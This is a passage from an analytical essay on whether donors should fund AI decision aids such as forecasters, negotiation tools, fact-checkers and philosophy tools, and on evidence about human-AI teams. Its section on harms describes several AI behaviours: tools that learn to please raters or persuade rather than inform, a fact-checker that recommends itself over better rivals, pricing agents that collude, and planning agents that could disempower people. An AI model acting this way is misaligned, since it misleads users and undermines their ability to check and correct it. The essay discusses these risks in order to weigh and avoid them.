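*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) puts this objection well, although Ozzie Gooen wants more AI analysis. He works at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes software for estimating and forecasting. He thinks conventional wisdom is often decent, which leaves few chances to do much better. In his view, leaders get major decisions wrong more often because of conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than because they lack intelligence, and somebody has often already recommended the right course. He also thinks strategy is only a small part of an organisation's success, and guesses that a 20 per cent improvement in a company's strategy might raise its profits by 0.5 per cent.

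Useful forecasts may not reach the person who needs them. The director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which advises governments and companies, once led the UK Treasury's team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine. In the essay *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the director recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. If a briefing contained a raw percentage, the minister's office or a senior official would probably send it back as too technical. Senior officials often didn't know which risks they should be looking at. Similarly, people building AI forecasting tools found that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

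The UK government and US intelligence have also run internal prediction markets, and both have closed. The essay gives no reasons for the closures. The forecasts may have been poor or the questions irrelevant, or senior people may have preferred not to see the answers. The closures do show that a government can have such a market and decide it can manage without it. The director is not neutral, having struggled to get funding for workshops while donors paid for platforms and research. But the essay criticizes forecasting's own supporters just as strongly, because they enjoy reading forecasts and entering tournaments but seldom seem to change a decision as a result.

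Businesses may not be easier customers, even though mistakes cost them money. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* names corporate strategy as an obvious place for forecasting to have taken hold, but describes forecasting by human judgement as a niche activity with little connection to most decisions.

### Abramovitch and Rosenberg on forecasting

In an April 2026 post, Marcus Abramovitch applies these complaints to how donors spend their money. He was the top-ranked forecaster on the website Manifold for about a year and won a five-figure sum on a real-money market, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He says donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He argues that they should be able to name decisions that went better because of it by now. Donors to other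 causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or about 200,000 people saved from dying of malaria.

Donors can reasonably fund projects that are unlikely to succeed, but Abramovitch says this only works if they stop funding the ones that fail. He also argues that if forecasts were so valuable, donors would mostly pay people to answer important questions, but instead they have paid for platforms and software. He compares this to blockchain, whose enthusiasts also started with a tool and then looked for problems it could solve. He thinks the funding continues because forecasting is fun, has become part of the movement's culture, and makes people feel they are improving the world's knowledge when they move a prediction market from 57 to 53 per cent.

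Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and acknowledges his interest in the matter, agreed with a surprising amount of this. He wrote that the impact of forecasting research had fallen far short of his hopes. He also said that much of that impact was confidential, such as the institute's influence on AI companies' policies for scaling up their models' capabilities and its advice to senior US national-security officials. His clearest public example is a smaller one, in which forecasters in one of the institute's tournaments predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and that this would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Their predictions helped inspire Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to invite proposals for better tests.

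Rosenberg also thinks his institute should be compared with think tanks or Our World in Data, which publishes statistics, rather than with bed nets and hens, because the benefits of such work are spread over many decisions and hard to trace. Donors and governments are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, and he thinks it is worth spending a very small fraction of that on clearer beliefs. He expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster, and to let officials include confidential documents in their questions.

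Abramovitch offered in reply to sign a non-disclosure agreement so he could see the secret cases. He accepted that the effects of research are difficult to measure, but said the institute could still estimate how much money a decision involved and how much more likely its work had made the change. He also asked when supporters would ever give up, and said people in almost every field can claim that AI will transform it.

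On the public evidence, Abramovitch has the stronger argument. The comparison with think tanks explains why proof of benefits is hard to find, but it gives no reason to assume that the benefits exist. However, he applies his own standard unevenly. He counts AI bills that "passed or almost passed" among the successes of other causes, though these are at best a step towards a benefit, much like a forecast that influences a grant.

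Influence can also be harmful. In one of the institute's tournaments, the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. A reader who thought even 1 per cent absurdly low suggested that the institute's advice might have made AI companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that its work with the companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

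Other readers gave better examples of changed decisions than Rosenberg had. One, who uses prediction markets every week, had used the odds of nuclear war to decide when people should evacuate Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and how many emergency bags to keep there. The economist Eva Vivalt wrote that she would now never run an experiment without forecasts of the result. Researchers who know roughly how large an effect to expect can work out how many participants they need to detect it, and avoid paying for a study that is too small or needlessly large. But both people already wanted a number, so their examples don't show that a forecast can influence somebody who would rather not have one.

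*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded appropriately* (2026), posted within days of Abramovitch's attack, argues that betting markets now predict elections better than polling averages do, which could help US Democrats send funds to the closest congressional races. A commenter asked why Republicans wouldn't benefit just as much. When two sides compete for the same seats, the benefits of a forecast available to both may cancel out.

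An employee of Founders Pledge, which has made several grants for forecasting, knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65 per cent forecast than on a 63 per cent one, and thought further gains in precision weren't worth paying for. But people who discussed a plan to start forecasting at a security think tank valued the work that goes into a forecast, because colleagues have to choose useful questions, break their reasoning into parts and find out where they disagree. The Swift Centre's director similarly says the benefit comes when two people in a room discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

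### What carries over to AI aids

Abramovitch's demand for evidence applies to any AI aid. A donor who pays for a fact-checker or a negotiation tool should be able to say which decision it is meant to improve, who makes that decision and why they would use its output. The donor should also decide in advance what would count as failure.

Much of what put people off forecasting applies less well to AI aids. A team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. When Alexander asked an AI system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, it took five minutes and cost $8. AI aids can also do more than produce percentages. They could help officials work out which risks to look at, or find the gaps in a memo before it goes to the minister, even if the memo contains no numbers. The Swift Centre's director would count a better-reasoned memo as a victory.

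Finnveden has another reason to expect AI forecasts to spread where human ones did not. He suspects that putting probabilities on things helps, but not enough for an outsider who does it to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, and professions change their habits slowly. AI developers already score their systems numerically. Once AI also has other advantages over the professionals, people will have strong incentives to switch to it.

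One reader compared forecasting to seat belts, which worked well but needed a deliberate effort before most people wore them. Abramovitch disagreed, replying that people adopted chatbots very quickly with little marketing, and that investors should avoid a start-up that says its product lacks only marketing. The popularity of chatbots is encouraging for AI aids because it shows that people will ask a machine for advice, though not that they will take advice they dislike.

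Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the probability at 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. His movement had recently committed its money and energy to getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and admitted that he was rejecting them the first time their forecasts really conflicted with his worldview. He may have been right, since AI specialists have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have, but a minister can always find a similar reason to reject an unwelcome forecast.

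The best reply to the whole objection is that leaders' incentives depend partly on what other people know. A minister can ignore a private forecast about hospital beds without consequence, but it is harder to ignore one that journalists, the opposition and the teachers' union are all quoting. One reader of Abramovitch's post drew this lesson from the Democrats' replacement of Joe Biden with Kamala Harris in 2024, arguing that prediction markets were valuable less for uncovering little-known facts than for making the situation too obvious to deny. Hadshar expects AI aids to make seizures of power harder in the same way. If this reply is right, funders should get tools to many people instead of concentrating on a few leaders.

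Part of the objection doesn't apply to coordination tools, which take conflicting interests as given and search for a deal that suits everyone. But they can't do much when someone profits from having no deal.

The objection about incentives weakens the objection that companies will supply these tools anyway, because if leaders don't want accurate advice, nobody will make much money selling it to them. Companies will probably serve people who lose money when they are wrong, such as traders, while the incentives problem is worst where mistakes hurt other people. The most promising users for a donor to help are those who want the right answer but can't pay for it, including many researchers and some officials. Nobody knows how many important decisions they make.

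### Funding the AI's own judgement

Some people would spend the money on improving AI's judgement instead of helping people use AI. Gooen wants "AI intellectuals", software that could identify which companies should replace their chief executives or which systems of government do most for economic growth, and that people would trust as much as the best human experts. He thinks existing technology is good enough to build them. The writers his own community trusts most rely mainly on public information, which an AI can also read. Most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy, so he suspects many important people would be fairly easy to outperform at it.

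This argument gets stronger as AI improves. If an AI's forecasts are already as good as those of the best people and keep getting better, a minister who adjusts them will usually make them worse. Money for interfaces and training would then support a partnership between people and AI that, as Licklider foresaw, would not last long. Improving the AI's own judgement would remain useful, and would reach everyone who uses a chatbot, including people who would never look for a special tool.

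A reader told Gooen that strategic advice is hard to test, so people may never trust it enough to use it. Gooen answered that people should be just as suspicious of most human experts. He suggests testing an AI by asking it to predict what particular experts would conclude after long thought, checking its arguments for contradictions, and seeing how well it plays strategy games. The Forecasting Research Institute is using one such game, Freeciv, to study forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real country.

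Some people who work on AI safety hope for much more. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is likely to end badly, an AI adviser with good judgement should warn people, and companies and governments could then agree to slow down. AI systems that do research might also conclude that they aren't yet good enough at alignment to build their successors safely, and help people arrange a pause. On this view, AI that reasons well about strategy could prevent the acceleration that makes supporters of AI aids worry about running out of time.

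AI developers have a commercial motive to train worries about racing out of their models, and a sycophantic adviser would tell an eager chief executive to carry on. Different advisers might also disagree. A shared warning could help companies that would hold back if they were sure the others would too, but if some are told that the race is safe, the cautious ones may feel they have to race as well. It may also be hard to improve AI's judgement without improving its other abilities, because philosophy and long-range strategy offer little data or feedback, and a method for learning from less would probably speed up AI progress in general.

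Organisations often ignore people who already have the right answer, as Gooen himself notes, and they could ignore a perfect AI adviser too. Many experts have warned about an intelligence explosion. An AI that agreed with them would make a difference only if people trusted it more than they trust those experts, or had already let it make the decision.

Supporters of Gooen's proposal and supporters of AI aids both want AI that is honest, well calibrated and good at questions nobody can quickly check, and they could share many of the same tests. They differ over how much people should hand over to AI. An AI aid, by definition, leaves the decision with a person. Gooen points out that people already leave the electronics of their computers to engineers, and expects future generations to find the details of government about as interesting as the workings of a refrigerator. But unlike with a refrigerator,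 people disagree about what a government is for, and they may not discover for years that its strategy was bad.

Supporters of AI aids can also reply that an AI's good judgement is no use to people who can't access it. Finnveden's essay for Forethought raises the possibility that developers won't be able to draw out all of an AI's knowledge. They can easily measure whether an AI has persuaded someone, and so train it to persuade, but it is harder to measure whether the claim it argued for is true. Research on how people can check an AI's arguments would therefore help on either view.

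Gooen thinks that if transformative AI were five years away, it might take about three of those years for AI intellectuals to become capable enough and for institutions to trust them. Even on this timetable, people would still be making the decisions for three years, with whatever help they had.

### The facts in dispute

Researchers could settle parts of these disputes by measuring how far specialised tools for evidence search, negotiation or ethics stay ahead of ordinary chatbots, as Metaculus has done for forecasting. A lead of a few weeks would favour leaving the work to companies, and a lead of a year or more would favour funding it, provided the lead lasts when new models appear.

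It is harder to find out how often powerful people would have decided differently with better information, because cases where experts were ignored are better known than cases where a good briefing prevented a mistake. Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would avoid that bias in at least one setting.

The choice between helping people and improving AI depends on whether a person working with an AI decides better than the AI alone, and for how much longer. It also depends on how much better than people AI can become. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because those events depend so much on chance. If they are right, AI will make good forecasts much cheaper but not much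 more accurate, and people will have something to add for longer. Alexander expects the answer to be clear within about two years. Forecasting contests can't show whether AI's judgement is improving as quickly on questions with no answer to check, such as what a government ought to want, or whether the people asking could tell if it were.

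## The case that the tools could do harm

A grant for a tool that companies would build anyway, or that leaders would ignore, only wastes money. Other grants could do harm, and might do more harm the better the tool works. An AI aid could speed up AI in general, help people with harmful aims, mislead its users without their noticing, or win so much trust that a better tool couldn't replace it. Most people who have written about these dangers also want the tools built, so they have little reason to exaggerate the dangers but may be too easily reassured.

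### Speeding up AI in general

A better forecasting system that helps a minister decide whether to close schools could also help an autonomous AI agent compare thousands of possible actions and choose the one that best serves its own goal. 80,000 Hours takes this risk seriously because it thinks AI systems that are very good at planning could disempower people, and better forecasting might improve their planning. An impressive tool could also draw money into AI research, which would leave less time to prepare for transformative AI.

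A reader of Forethought's essay on automated research described a broader problem, which is that an AI that reasons better will tend to be a better researcher, including on AI itself. Much of good research is working out what the problem is, what people already know and what follows from it. The reader doubted that the trade-off was one for one, but still hoped that better reasoning would make the AI race somewhat saner.

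The funder Coefficient Giving considered this risk before offering $8–10 million for work on AI forecasting and sound reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals* mentions that projects might produce useful training data or encourage developers to chase higher benchmark scores. Coefficient Giving still judged that the net effect was more likely to be good, because the sum was fairly modest and the projects would mostly apply models to particular tasks instead of improving the underlying models. It also reasoned that helping models express what they know more accurately should make them more transparent and better calibrated, qualities it considers central to preventing catastrophes. It tried to define the programme to avoid rewarding deception or the ability to act independently.

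The point about size is the most convincing. If companies spend $100 billion a year on AI (a round figure for illustration) and progress is proportional to spending, another $10 million buys less than an hour of progress. The same money could bring a tool forward by months if hardly anyone else is funding it. But this reasoning fails if a project discovers a method that every AI company can copy. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, recommend benchmarks because a good measure tends to speed up whatever it measures. A benchmark for long-range strategy could therefore speed up a dangerous capability, though one for calibration may do little harm.

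Coefficient Giving's attempt to avoid dangerous abilities is less reassuring. Coefficient Giving was especially interested in AI forecasters that would match or beat people. A forecaster doesn't act by itself, but an agent can consult one.

Forethought's reply depends on how close a tool is to AI research. A negotiation tool is far from it, so it could affect the pace of AI only by adding to the hype or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and these effects would partly cancel out. But automating research in one field might make research in other fields easier to automate. Forethought would weigh the lost preparation time against the benefit of having the tool sooner. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks fact-checkers are much safer to build than tools for strategic planning or persuasion.

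### Helping people with harmful aims

People who understand the world and coordinate well usually get more of what they want, and sometimes what they want hurts others. Suppose ten firms secretly agree to keep a product's price high and share the profits equally. Any firm could cheat by charging a penny less, and it would take the whole market until the others noticed and started a price war that wiped out everyone's profits. Suppose also that each firm values next year's profits at 85 per cent of this year's.

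An AI monitor that detects cheating quickly could keep a cartel together. Suppose each firm gets a tenth of the market's profit by keeping to the agreement, and values each year's profit at 85% of the previous year's. Keeping to the agreement is then worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about two-thirds of a year's total profit (35 weeks' worth). If cheating takes a year to discover, a cheat gets the whole market's profit for 52 weeks, so the firms cheat and the cartel collapses. If the monitor reveals cheating within a week, the cheat gets one week's profit and gives up about 32 weeks' worth, so the cartel survives. Governments would want the same kind of monitor to check compliance with a treaty on dangerous AI.

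Firms may not even need an agreement to keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which pricing algorithms did so without communicating. Most of these studies used nearly identical algorithms in very simple markets, so the paper studies a repeated pricing game between agents that differ, all based on the AI model DeepSeek-R1. The earlier results may overstate the danger, because real firms differ in patience, among other things. In an example with ten firms, a single firm that cared little about the future could break the cartel.

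In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes the general problem as partial coordination. When a politician buys a citizen's vote, both gain, but the people affected by the politician's decisions lose. Better coordination between the two would make this worse.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* accepts that such tools could help crime rings, coup plotters and AI companies that collude against everyone else. One of its proposals, "background networking", would search people's private data to find others with compatible aims. If too many organisations can see the data, they can use it for surveillance, but if nobody can see it, criminals can find partners unobserved. Forethought isn't sure how to solve this. Another proposed tool would look for weaknesses in constitutions and company charters, which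 reformers could fix but plotters could also exploit. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry about tools that let people bind themselves to a future action, because someone who can prove they will carry out a threat can extort people more easily.

80,000 Hours replies that people with malicious intentions are "just not that common", and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings or from failing to find a better deal. That is plausible, but the firms in a cartel just want higher profits, and a coup may need only a few people in the right positions. Forethought also notes that self-serving reasoning can cause much of the harm even when nobody is scheming. For example, a company might train an AI adviser partly on whether its advice raises the company's profits, without thinking about how this would bias the advice.

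Much therefore depends on who gets the tools first. 80,000 Hours expects the most powerful people and organisations to have the best ones by default. AI negotiation may use a lot of computing power, which would favour the rich, and Forethought expects diplomats to adopt it more slowly than businesses. An early lead could also grow, because an investor with the best forecasts could spend the profits on better ones. Forethought also considers that an elite might keep accurate information to itself and deliberately confuse everyone else. Hadshar's argument that AI aids would make seizures of power harder assumes that journalists, judges and voters would have good tools too.

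For this reason, 80,000 Hours wants the tools to be widely available, and says this may take dedicated effort. Forethought adds that the public could use coordination tools to organise against cartels and plotters. It also thinks somebody will almost certainly build these tools eventually, and that careful people who start early can influence which versions spread. It considers some uses fairly safe, such as an AI that openly helps a group find common ground, but calls speeding up coordination technology in general "somewhat fraught".

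### Tools that learn to please

Epistemic misalignment means that a tool steers people's beliefs towards something other than the truth in a way they can't detect. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose developers want an AI that helps officials think about what people today owe to future generations. They have a model write several answers to each question, ask people to pick the most helpful, and adjust the model to write more answers like those.

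Forethought points out that people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether a philosophical idea clarifies something or merely feels satisfying. Raters might compare an answer offering a neat principle that seems to settle the question with one that explains why the principle fails in an important case and leaves them less certain. If they pick the neat answer slightly more often, the model learns to give neat answers, and the developers see its ratings rise and conclude that it is improving. If a model that forecasts demand for hospital beds learned to please its users in this way, developers could soon find out by checking its forecasts against hospital records, but they have no comparable check for philosophical answers.

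People may rate an AI tool's answers higher because they are more accurate or only because they are more appealing. Suppose each rating is the sum of an answer's accuracy and its appeal, which are unrelated and follow bell curves. If the two have the same standard deviation, picking the top-rated answers improves both by the same amount, so half of the rise in ratings reflects greater accuracy. If appeal's standard deviation is three times as large as accuracy's, only a tenth does. The answers still become more accurate, but users' confidence may grow much faster than it should. When the truth is complicated or unwelcome, appeal and accuracy conflict, and more training on ratings can make the answers less accurate. Researchers have measured one example, sycophancy, in existing AI assistants.

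Very long-range forecasts have a similar problem, because the right answers will come too late to train today's models. The most serious cases involve high-stakes philosophical questions. Forethought imagines a tool misleading people about consciousness, so that they hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are.

A lack of ground truth is dangerous when a training method makes a tool very persuasive and capable while aiming it at slightly the wrong goal. If the lack of ground truth only stops developers from improving a tool, the tool stays mediocre, and Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful by relying on the sensible judgement of ordinary models.

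Developers could pay people to judge the answers more carefully, but human judgement will become relatively expensive as AI does more of the development work. Using another AI as the judge would be cheaper, but someone would have to check that AI. Suppose the first AI judge slightly favours confident answers, and each AI trained on a judge's verdicts becomes the judge for the next. If each passes on 90 per cent of its bias, about a third of the original bias remains after ten rounds, whereas if each increases the bias by 10 per cent, it grows to 2.6 times its original size. Without known correct answers to check against, the developers may not be able to tell which is happening.

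Human oversight can introduce errors. Speakers on Forethought's podcast discussed the risk that people will select against moral conclusions that seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. For example, in a society that took slavery for granted, many people would have rated the case for abolition poorly.

### Wei Dai and the problem of metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, thinks better ratings won't be enough, because nobody understands what makes philosophical reasoning good. The study of this question is called metaphilosophy.

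In the 2019 post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Philosophy may be able to solve almost any problem, but it is very slow. Someone can always produce another counterargument, whereas in mathematics a proof can end a debate. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that keeps editing its answer. The computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether the current one is final.

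Developers could train an AI to imitate human philosophers, but Dai sees no good way to check that it would eventually reach the same conclusions. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to what one has heard. An AI might learn to evaluate arguments, and developers could then search for the arguments it scores highest. But it would have little data for learning to propose new ideas, and developers cannot observe how a philosopher's thinking changes. An AI without those abilities might agree with philosophers on every question they have considered so far but be badly wrong about a new one.

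A commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and acting only on conclusions that were acceptable under most of them. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

A companion post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, lists ways things could still go right. People could solve the important philosophical problems in advance, understand philosophy well enough to program it into an AI, or have AI learn it from people. They could also stop technological progress and think for thousands or millions of years, or build AI that accepts correction from users who care about philosophy. Dai expects any of these routes to be hard to follow without something going wrong.

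Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most optimistic about the last route, since an AI that accepted correction could also help people with the philosophy. He suspected that AI might narrow the gap between technical and philosophical progress, because people are only just capable of philosophy and AI may have more room to improve on them there. But Dai expects developers to neglect philosophy because customers pay more for technical ability. The money now going into AI for software and science makes Dai's prediction look more likely, at least for the next few years.

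When Forethought's essay on automated research appeared in April 2026, Dai asked why it raised this concern without proposing to solve metaphilosophy. One of its authors replied that solving it seemed very difficult and might not be enough, because people might not care about doing good philosophy even if they knew how. The author was aiming for many measures that would each help a little, as a middle course between a full solution and pure luck. Dai worried that the heads of AI companies would read such essays and assume the problem was under control, and asked for a sentence or two about the remaining risk. That request seems fair, since few readers outside the field would know how much risk there was.

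The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, argues that AI is reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, to become good at philosophy. Dai doesn't rule this out, and accepts that the problem might more or less solve itself. They disagree largely about whether a reasonable likelihood is good enough when a mistake could be permanent.

### Early tools that people can't replace

An early AI tool could keep people's trust even after a better one appears, a problem Forethought calls trust lock-in. Suppose a free fact-checker launches two years before any serious rival. Newspapers link to it, schools teach children to use it, and other software relies on its verdicts. But it is mediocre, or its owner has slanted it on a few subjects that affect the business. When a better fact-checker arrives, many people ask the old one whether to switch, and it recommends itself. Forethought thinks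 a mediocre product with a commercial motive is more likely than one designed to manipulate people.

Forecasting tools are easier to replace than fact-checkers, because the developers of a new one can publish its results and show that it is more accurate. People who trust an old fact-checker will think a new one is wrong whenever the two disagree.

Forethought leans against holding such a tool back until it is very good, though people worried about misplaced trust might prefer to wait. Some tool will have the advantage of being first, and if those people stay out, they leave that advantage to someone less careful. Responsible builders may also be losing an advantage they have now. Tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which they tend to have more of. As AI automates the work, computing power will matter more, and anyone with enough money can buy that.

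The argument for building first is weaker because careless developers can make it too. Building first helps only if the new tool is better or easier to replace than the one that would otherwise have become the standard, and people are not good at judging this about their own work. It may also be too late to be first, since many people already ask general chatbots what is true.

Forethought's main remedy is to make tools open enough for outsiders to inspect how they work and measure how they behave. An auditor could give a fact-checker the same claim from politicians of different parties and compare the verdicts, or check whether it rates itself more highly than its record justifies. Because few organisations have both plenty of money and good incentives, Forethought suggests that those with less money but better incentives publish evaluations of other developers' tools. This could cost less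 than building a rival tool and would give large developers a reason to improve theirs.

Audits like these can detect favouritism even when the right answer is unknown, but they can't show that a consistent and impartial tool is wrong about ethics. Openness can also make the other dangers worse. Publishing a tool that finds weaknesses in constitutions gives it to plotters as well as reformers, and a public benchmark may speed up development of the ability it measures.

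### Which projects the objections rule out

Acceleration is a reason to fund nothing only if even a tiny speed-up would be unacceptable. Otherwise, it is mainly an argument against stronger forecasting and planning systems. The risk of misuse is a good reason to avoid tools for coordinating in secret or making binding threats, but a weak reason to avoid a better search engine for medical studies. Trust lock-in is a reason to fund independent tests of a tool before promoting it.

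Epistemic misalignment is the closest thing to a general objection, because users can't correct errors they can't detect. Suppose a tool would cut the risk of a disaster by a tenth if it were reliable, but raise it by three-tenths if it misled people. A funder should then support it only if they are more than 75 per cent confident that it is reliable. They can reach that confidence for a tool that traces a quotation to its source, because users can check the source themselves. Nobody yet knows how to justify so much confidence in a tool that advises governments on whether AI systems are conscious.

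Dai goes further in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, arguing that some of the risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. Someone who agrees might prefer to fund a campaign for a pause. They might still want to fund tools for checking compliance, since countries are more likely to agree to a pause if they can tell whether others are keeping to it.

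A project that avoids one danger may be more exposed to another. Forecasting tools are among the easiest to check against real outcomes, but forecasting is close to planning, and companies already pay for it. Philosophy tools have few paying customers and are less likely to speed up dangerous technology, but their errors would be among the hardest to catch. A funder could therefore follow 80,000 Hours' advice to choose neglected projects that are hard to misuse and unlikely to advance dangerous abilities, and still pay for a philosophy tool that misled its users.

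## Whether people decide better with AI help

The case for funding AI aids assumes that people make better decisions with them. Researchers test this by comparing people who have an AI's help with people who don't, or by comparing a person and an AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. It is easy to mistake a good result on one comparison for a good result on the other.

### Beating oneself and beating the AI

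Suppose an official has to predict whether each of 100 hospitals will run out of beds next week. The official alone gets 60 right, and the AI alone gets 80 right. When the official can see the AI's predictions, the official gets 74 right. The AI has helped a great deal, but using its predictions unchanged would have got six more hospitals right.

This happens because the official has to choose when to believe the AI. Suppose that, out of 100 hospitals, both are right about 50 and both are wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 40, and the AI is right about 30 of those. An official who can't tell good advice from bad, and follows the AI in 70 per cent of these disagreements, gets 21 of those 30 right and three of the remaining 10, for a total of 74. Following the AI every time would give 80. To beat that, the official has to pick the right answer in more than three-quarters of the disagreements.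 An official who always picked correctly would reach 90.

There is less to gain if the official and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If their separate scores stay at 60 and 80 but both are wrong about 18 hospitals instead of 10, they disagree about only 24, and the AI is right about 22 of those. Even by choosing the right answer every time they disagree, the official would score only 82. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds a mathematical theory around how much the errors of the person and the AI overlap and how well each one's confidence matches whether they are right.

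An AI aid leaves the decision with a person, so the first comparison shows whether the aid works. The second shows how much performance, as the experiment scored it, is lost by keeping the person in charge. A ministry might accept six fewer correct predictions because it wants somebody accountable, or because the official may hear about a nurses' strike that isn't in the AI's data. But where the AI could safely and lawfully decide alone, a poor result on the second comparison supports Gooen's view that the money should go into improving the AI's own judgement.

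### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. To compare accuracy on one task with quality scores on another, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary (their standard deviation).

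On this measure, people with AI beat people without it by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 out of 100 people without it. But people and AI together scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone, so on average it would have been better to use only the stronger one.

When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination fell short by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it came out 0.19 ahead. That gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. The researchers suggest that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in that AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole task and the person then chose between their answers.

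An even bigger difference depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. One team's experiments illustrate this, using the same screen, the same pool of volunteers and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. In identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

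Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The hotel reviews fit this explanation. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time about whether a review is fake barely does better than a coin toss, and has little basis for overruling the AI.

Chatbots might produce different results, since a user can question them and ask for reasons. The same three researchers therefore built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), extracts the numbers and keeps updating the totals. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results up to 26 October 2026, covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53, but the combination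 again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

The ranges of uncertainty around the old and new shortfalls overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the new shortfall to 0.20, so the difference is not good evidence that people and AI are getting worse at working together. The overall pattern has hardly changed, even though the kind of AI is very different.

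These averages could be misleading for several reasons. Small experiments reported bigger gains from AI than large ones did, as would happen if researchers tend not to publish small studies with disappointing results, so the true benefit to people may be less than 0.53. The shortfall may also be overstated, because every measured score includes some luck. When the person and the AI are about equally good, comparing the combination with whichever scored higher often means comparing it with whichever was luckier. And because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, many of the models in it are older than the ones people use now.

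The second comparison also rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people made better decisions about how much stock to order when they had a language model's advice. Everyone began with a recommendation from a standard mathematical method. Given only that recommendation, neither people nor a language model scored above 0.484 on average. People who also saw the language model's advice averaged 0.534, about 10 per cent more, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This was a decision task, so the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found on average aren't inevitable. However, the experiment covered only three versions of the stock problem, and stock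 decisions are much easier to score than government policy.

### Trials with doctors and patients

Medicine has some of the best evidence on consequential decisions, because researchers there are used to running randomised trials and can often agree on what counts as a good answer.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors, 26 of them fully qualified specialists and 24 still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4, then one of the best models. Experts scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and gave credit for weighing the evidence and choosing sensible next steps as well as for the diagnosis.

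The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, and the data were consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 alone did much better, with a median score of 92 per cent. Its estimated lead over doctors working without it was 16 points, though with so few cases the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30.

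Results were better when doctors had to decide what to do for a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 doctors worked through five cases. Half of the doctors used GPT-4, and the other half used only conventional sources. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

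Another group of researchers suspected that the problem in the diagnosis trial was how doctors used the chatbot. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used either conventional sources or a version of GPT-4 set up as a collaborator. The clinician and the AI each gave a diagnosis, and the AI then pointed out where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on both. Clinicians with conventional sources scored 75 per cent. Those with the collaborator scored 85 per cent if the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent if they went first. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but its lead over the clinicians with the collaborator could have been due to chance.

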